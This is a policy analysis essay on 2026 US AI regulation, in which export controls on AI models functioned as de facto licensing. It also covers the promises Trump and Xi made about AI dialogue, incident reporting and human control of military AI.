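Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare on 13 October. At the time, the administration still hadn't published its framework for testing models, although it had reportedly finished it in early August. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether a company that took part could still share its models with foreign governments.

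Conner had set out the reasoning more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single measure amounts to licensing, but the government now influences who gets a powerful model early and when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product, so it couldn't treat the request as optional.

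People with very different politics agree with Conner. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right, said events had confirmed the foundation's earlier warning that the June order would create involuntary preapproval. Lutnick's wording also supports Conner. In his post withdrawing the controls, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that a "license is no longer required" to export the models and that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

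"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June and early July. It is harder to tell whether the phrase still fits, because a secret framework could be stricter than the June measures or much looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if important developers stay out. After what happened to Anthropic, few developers are likely to risk staying out.

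### How the promise may have shaped the controls

Trump's promises didn't stop his government from restraining the industry, but they may have affected how it did so. In May his economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Within weeks the administration was deciding when particular companies could release particular models, though officials apparently had to avoid calling this licensing.

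The word "voluntary" may simply reflect legal limits. Just Security, an online law journal, noted that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. That would have been true even if Trump had promised the industry nothing. But the law didn't require him to include a reassurance about licensing in the order, or the White House to publicise it. That reassurance is the best evidence that the earlier promises shaped the text.

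The reassurance gave companies very little protection. It covered only powers created by that section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, so the letter to Anthropic did not strictly contradict it. The order also stated that it gave nobody any right enforceable in court against the government. Like the governments that resolved at Bletchley to act "as appropriate", Trump had made a promise he could keep while doing what it seemed to rule out.

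Export controls also suited a government that had promised to beat foreign rivals, because they formally restrict foreigners. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), officials had never before used these laws to control who could simply use an AI model. Under the June order, the government would test models only for their ability to help with cyberattacks, using classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted. Keeping such tools from enemies is easy to reconcile with winning a race. Holding back a model because its developers might lose control of it would be harder to justify, and the 2026 measures did not attempt this.

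This may have left the companies worse off than open regulation would have. A licensing law would normally set standards that developers could read in advance and give them a way to appeal. Anthropic instead got a letter on a Friday afternoon with no details of the alleged danger. Biden's order had placed only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, by Conner's count. Politico reported that by the end of June, some in the industry were longing for regulation of that sort (PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026)).

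If the promise not to regulate kept Trump from asking Congress for such a law, it trapped him into using a worse method for something he had already decided to do. But he may have preferred to decide case by case, as Conner fears, because published rules would restrict the government as well as the companies. The administration could remove some of this doubt by publishing its framework.

### The many uses of "leadership"

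Officials and legislators have used American leadership to argue for quite different policies.

| Date | Who invoked leadership or the race | In support of |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Trump, in an executive order | Removing Biden's policies, and building AI free from "ideological bias" |
| December 2025 | Trump, in an executive order | Acting against state AI laws |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump, speaking to reporters | Refusing to sign the order on early access |
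| 2 June 2026 | Trump, in an executive order | Setting up early access after all |
| 18 June 2026 | Members of Congress, in a letter to the Commerce Department | Clear criteria for any controls on AI models |
| 30 June 2026 | Lutnick, announcing the end of the controls | The review that had kept Fable off the market |

The clearest appeal to American leadership by legislators in this dispute was a letter of 18 June from Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from California (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). He asked what principled distinctions the department was drawing between models and argued that developers needed guidance if the United States was to preserve its leadership, but he did not oppose every restriction. Twelve days later Lutnick wrote that his department's review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

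Trump's original pledges left room for required testing. The action plan also gave priority to evaluating models, assessing their risks to national security and protecting against biological threats, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies. In its June fact sheet, the White House objected only to "unnecessary" regulation. An administration that considers a test necessary can require it without breaking its promise. It could also argue that a catastrophe caused by an American model would set the country back more than a month's delay would.

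That argument may well be right, but a pledge that can justify either testing a model or releasing it untested can't hold a government to one of them. This looseness has more support in the record than any other possible effect of the leadership pledges. Officials could easily change course in June because they never had to say that winning mattered less.

The promise to leave companies alone was clearer, and people noticed when the administration moved away from it. Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote that the administration had promised to get out of the industry's way but now had a "shadow AI policy" of unpredictable interventions. PYMNTS called it a "regulatory rug-pull". The complaints came mostly from technology companies and policy experts, a small group with unusual access to the president. In May a few phone calls from this group were enough to delay the order. The government went ahead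 in June anyway, perhaps because officials had become more worried about the models than about the companies' anger.

### Whether race language moves voters

Before these pledges, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no country was racing. People who believed the winner would gain a lasting advantage might cut corners on safety and find it harder to talk to the other side.

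Trump's refusal to sign on 21 May fits their warning, since he gave up a safety measure, at least for a while, to protect a lead. His own voters seem to have been less convinced that protecting the lead justified this. That same week, more than 60 of his prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published the day after the refusal and reported by Kahn, found that 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security.

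The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people often agree with a sensible-sounding safeguard when a pollster mentions no drawbacks. But these majorities are large enough that they would still be majorities if the poll had overstated support considerably. These voters had also been hearing Trump talk about American leadership in AI for years, and fewer of them would probably have supported testing if they had thought it would help China.

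An experiment like Tomz's could measure the effect of talk about an AI race more directly. Half the respondents would read about a plan to test new models, and the other half would also read Trump's argument that the plan could make the country lose its lead. Any difference in support would show how persuasive that argument is. If researchers told some people in each half that the president had promised the industry he wouldn't regulate it, they could also see whether people minded the broken promise.

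## What American and Chinese leaders have promised each other

While Donald Trump was telling American voters he would beat China in AI, he was also making promises about AI to China's president, Xi Jinping. The two met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Both governments have confirmed that they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. They have also confirmed a promise Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The most ambitious promises reported this year are harder to confirm, because they come from television interviews with Trump and his treasury secretary and do not appear in the official Chinese accounts.

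### Two accounts of each meeting

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries.

On AI, Trump and Xi agreed only to hold talks when they met in Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had promoted the deals the trip secured for American workers, farmers and industry.

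The talks took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them during a round of trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After the visit, the two governments published almost identical passages on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

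The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list didn't use the term. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump and the ordinary word for AI when paraphrasing Xi. As with the footnote to the San Francisco Declaration, a government could later use the difference as an excuse, in this case for not reporting an accident.

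The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

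| Meeting | Promise | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official summary | Official summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Bessent took part in the talks in September | Foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange by or in November, and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
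| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, on NBC | Absent from the official accounts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | Absent from the official accounts |

The Chinese omissions don't show that Trump and Bessent made anything up. Beijing may have accepted the point in the meeting but not wanted to be quoted on it, or Bessent may have heard Xi's general remark about human control as agreement to something more specific. Without a shared text, nobody outside the meeting can tell which happened.

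### Whether the 2024 promise survived

Neither government has withdrawn the Lima statement, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described it in 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither the Geneva talks nor the State Department post that helped run them outlasted Biden's presidency. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. The Lima statement has outlasted the talks, whereas after the AI summits the safety institutes lasted better than the language of the declarations.

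The Lima promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was easy to keep. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear strategy, and Congress endorsed a similar principle in the annual defence law a month after Lima. It is also hard to imagine a leader of either country wanting software to start a nuclear war without him. The promise would have been more demanding if it had covered the systems that detect an attack and recommend a response. Under the Lima statement, a president with ten minutes to act on a machine's warning would still count as controlling the decision.

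The September passages on AI didn't repeat the promise. They dealt with talks and incidents, and the Chinese list of outcomes mentioned nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. Xi's phrase in Shenzhen, "under human control", covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it came in one leader's call for cooperation and committed neither side to anything definite.

Under Bessent's account, the promise would cover military operations in general, not just nuclear weapons. Some of the Chinese scholars whose views appeared in the newsletter aisafetychina had proposed building on the 2024 consensus in this way. The Chinese government still hasn't told its own people that Xi agreed to the wider promise.

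### What would count as breaking the promises

Trump and Xi's promise on military AI may not have been precise, since Bessent described it in at least two ways in a single interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

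The first version would forbid a great deal. Some warships already carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. If AI ran such a gun, each shot would need a human. Under the second version, a general could order an attack by a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets, since a human had launched the operation. American policy may already meet that standard, because a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A week after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

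It is just as hard to say what would break the promise of guardrails. On the day Trump told NBC about them, he also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He didn't contradict himself, because the leaders hadn't defined the guardrails.

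The incident channel is more definite, because diplomats can see whether it exists, but they can't yet see when either side must use it. Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House hadn't defined an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide what threatens the other. Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

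Neither government has clearly broken any of these promises. The American chip rule of November came out days before the Shenzhen meeting, but none of the promises covers chips. There has been no open breach for anyone to punish, so evidence about the consequences of one has to come from elsewhere.

### Who could punish a breach in China

American journalists and members of Congress could quote Bessent if the Pentagon deployed a weapon that started major attacks by itself. Chinese citizens could, in principle, also object to a broken promise, and experiments suggest that some would.

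In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe published two survey experiments conducted in China on the country's territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of a government that did nothing if it had first explicitly threatened to use force, as Tomz had found among Americans. But vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed. Approval also rose when officials justified restraint by saying that China would succeed later. A Chinese leader can therefore gain support by sounding firm, as long as he doesn't say exactly what he will do.

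Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found in a survey experiment that a Chinese government could reduce public opposition to backing down in a crisis with Japan over disputed islands. It could, for instance, turn to economic sanctions instead of force or appeal to China's image of itself as a peaceful country. An appeal to peace would help a leader who was retreating from a threat, but it would be a poor excuse for breaking a promise of restraint.

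All three experiments concern threats, and in each the researchers told respondents what the government had said and done. Real citizens would depend on the press for that information, as the voters in Slantchev's model do. The state runs or supervises the news media in China, and details of military AI are secret everywhere. Chinese readers of Xinhua haven't learned that Xi is supposed to have made a promise about military decisions.

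The Chinese government can also decide how much public anger foreigners see. Weiss compared two crises with the United States. In 1999 Beijing allowed protests after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 it held them back after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. She argued that allowing protests showed foreign governments that compromise would be dangerous at home, and that stopping them showed a willingness to settle. A government with this choice can use a domestic audience to look resolute, but it is unlikely to encourage one that could hold it to restraint.

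Senior officials might punish a leader where the public can't. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that dictatorships can make believable threats when regime insiders can remove the leader, but that one-man regimes can't make such threats. Xi abolished the presidency's term limit in 2018 and has since filled the top of the party with allies. His colleagues could probably still object to a humiliating retreat over Taiwan, but they seem unlikely to confront him over an autonomous weapon that went further than he had told Trump it would.

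The remaining source of pressure is foreign audiences. China wants other countries to see it as the responsible AI power, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times). Xi has now publicly called for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen. If China deployed weapons that chose their own targets, a partner government or a rival could quote him, as Central Europeans quoted the European Community's old declarations. Xi's repeated phrase therefore has some value, even though it commits him to nothing precise. The pressure would be mild, since few partners would risk losing Chinese investment over the issue.

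The American record now contains a promise about military decisions that the Chinese record lacks, so the United States is more likely than China to be trapped by it. The risk is small for now because Bessent's weaker version requires little.

### What to promise in public and what to settle in private

Governments lose something by conceding in public, so they may reject a public demand that they would accept in private. Shuhei Kurizaki made this argument about military threats in 2007, in reply to models in which only public threats count. A public threat makes it harder for the leader who issues it to back down, but it also makes it harder for the other leader to give in, because his own audience would see him do it.

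Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company's AI agents are attacking American banks and Washington wants Beijing to shut them down. Beijing would lose 10 by shutting them down and 12 from the sanctions that Washington threatens if it refuses. If Beijing is sure that the threat is real, it accepts a private demand. If Washington makes the demand in public, Beijing also loses 5 by visibly giving way. Its loss from complying is then 15, so it refuses and accepts the sanctions, and the attacks continue. A private demand also fails if Beijing doubts the threat enough to put the chance of sanctions below five in six.

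Both leaders have limited what they can openly concede. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that the talks in September went ahead even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump has told his supporters that he won't let rules hold the technology back, so he would lose face if he signed an agreement with China to limit American models, though officials can discuss such limits quietly as a technical matter. Xi has committed himself to self-reliance and would find it similarly awkward to let American inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

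Secrecy is more useful for warnings than for promises of restraint. A government that has lost control of an AI system will admit that failure sooner to one foreign official than to the world. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina warned that one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A private message could prevent that mistake within minutes.

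A private promise of restraint lacks most of what could hold a government to it. Legislators can't quote it, allies can't notice a breach, and a new administration may not know that it exists. A government that breaks it risks only the other side's trust. It would be sensible to publish the rules and keep their use confidential. For example, Washington and Beijing could announce what counts as an incident and how quickly each must report one, but keep the reports private.

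A channel also works only if somebody answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, apparently to show Beijing's displeasure, although the two militaries had a secure line. Beijing could do the same during an AI incident, when the delay might matter more. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might reduce this problem, but they set no date for it.

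### Talks about talks, or a beginning

Sceptics can point to a thin record. Before the September summit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May talks had ended with nothing signed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". If officials may discuss risks but may not agree to rules, they can hardly make promises that anyone would need to hold them to.

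Others think the mistake is asking for rules at this stage. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants the dialogue to produce agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes the two governments will define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls both hopes unrealistic for the next phase and argues that the governments shouldn't treat the talks as arms control. The Tsinghua scholar likewise rejected a "sweeping cooperation framework" and preferred exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to report incidents.

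In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue, and precedent supports them. They find that American and Chinese officials have kept up such talks when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides benefited. Their main model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air.

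That agreement is still in force, but in August 2022 Beijing cancelled its meetings and suspended talks on climate change to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. The officers didn't meet again until 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the Geneva dialogue on AI, like the climate talks, partly as a means of steadying the whole relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risks. A government that values talks mainly as a sign of good relations will be tempted to suspend them when relations turn bad, which is when an incident is most dangerous.

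Placing the AI talks inside the trade negotiations has a similar drawback, since a quarrel over tariffs could stop them. But it gives the talks two senior leaders who meet often and want results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That seems right, since the channel would be useful even if neither government ever accepted a limit on its models.

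Officials have met once under Trump, in New York. The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were setting up direct channels for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), which reported his remarks on 11 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. The new trade council, by contrast, held its first meeting on 13 November.

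If the officials didn't meet, the two governments missed the only date they had set for AI. Either could deny missing the date by counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Neither has much reason to accuse the other, because both would be at fault. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
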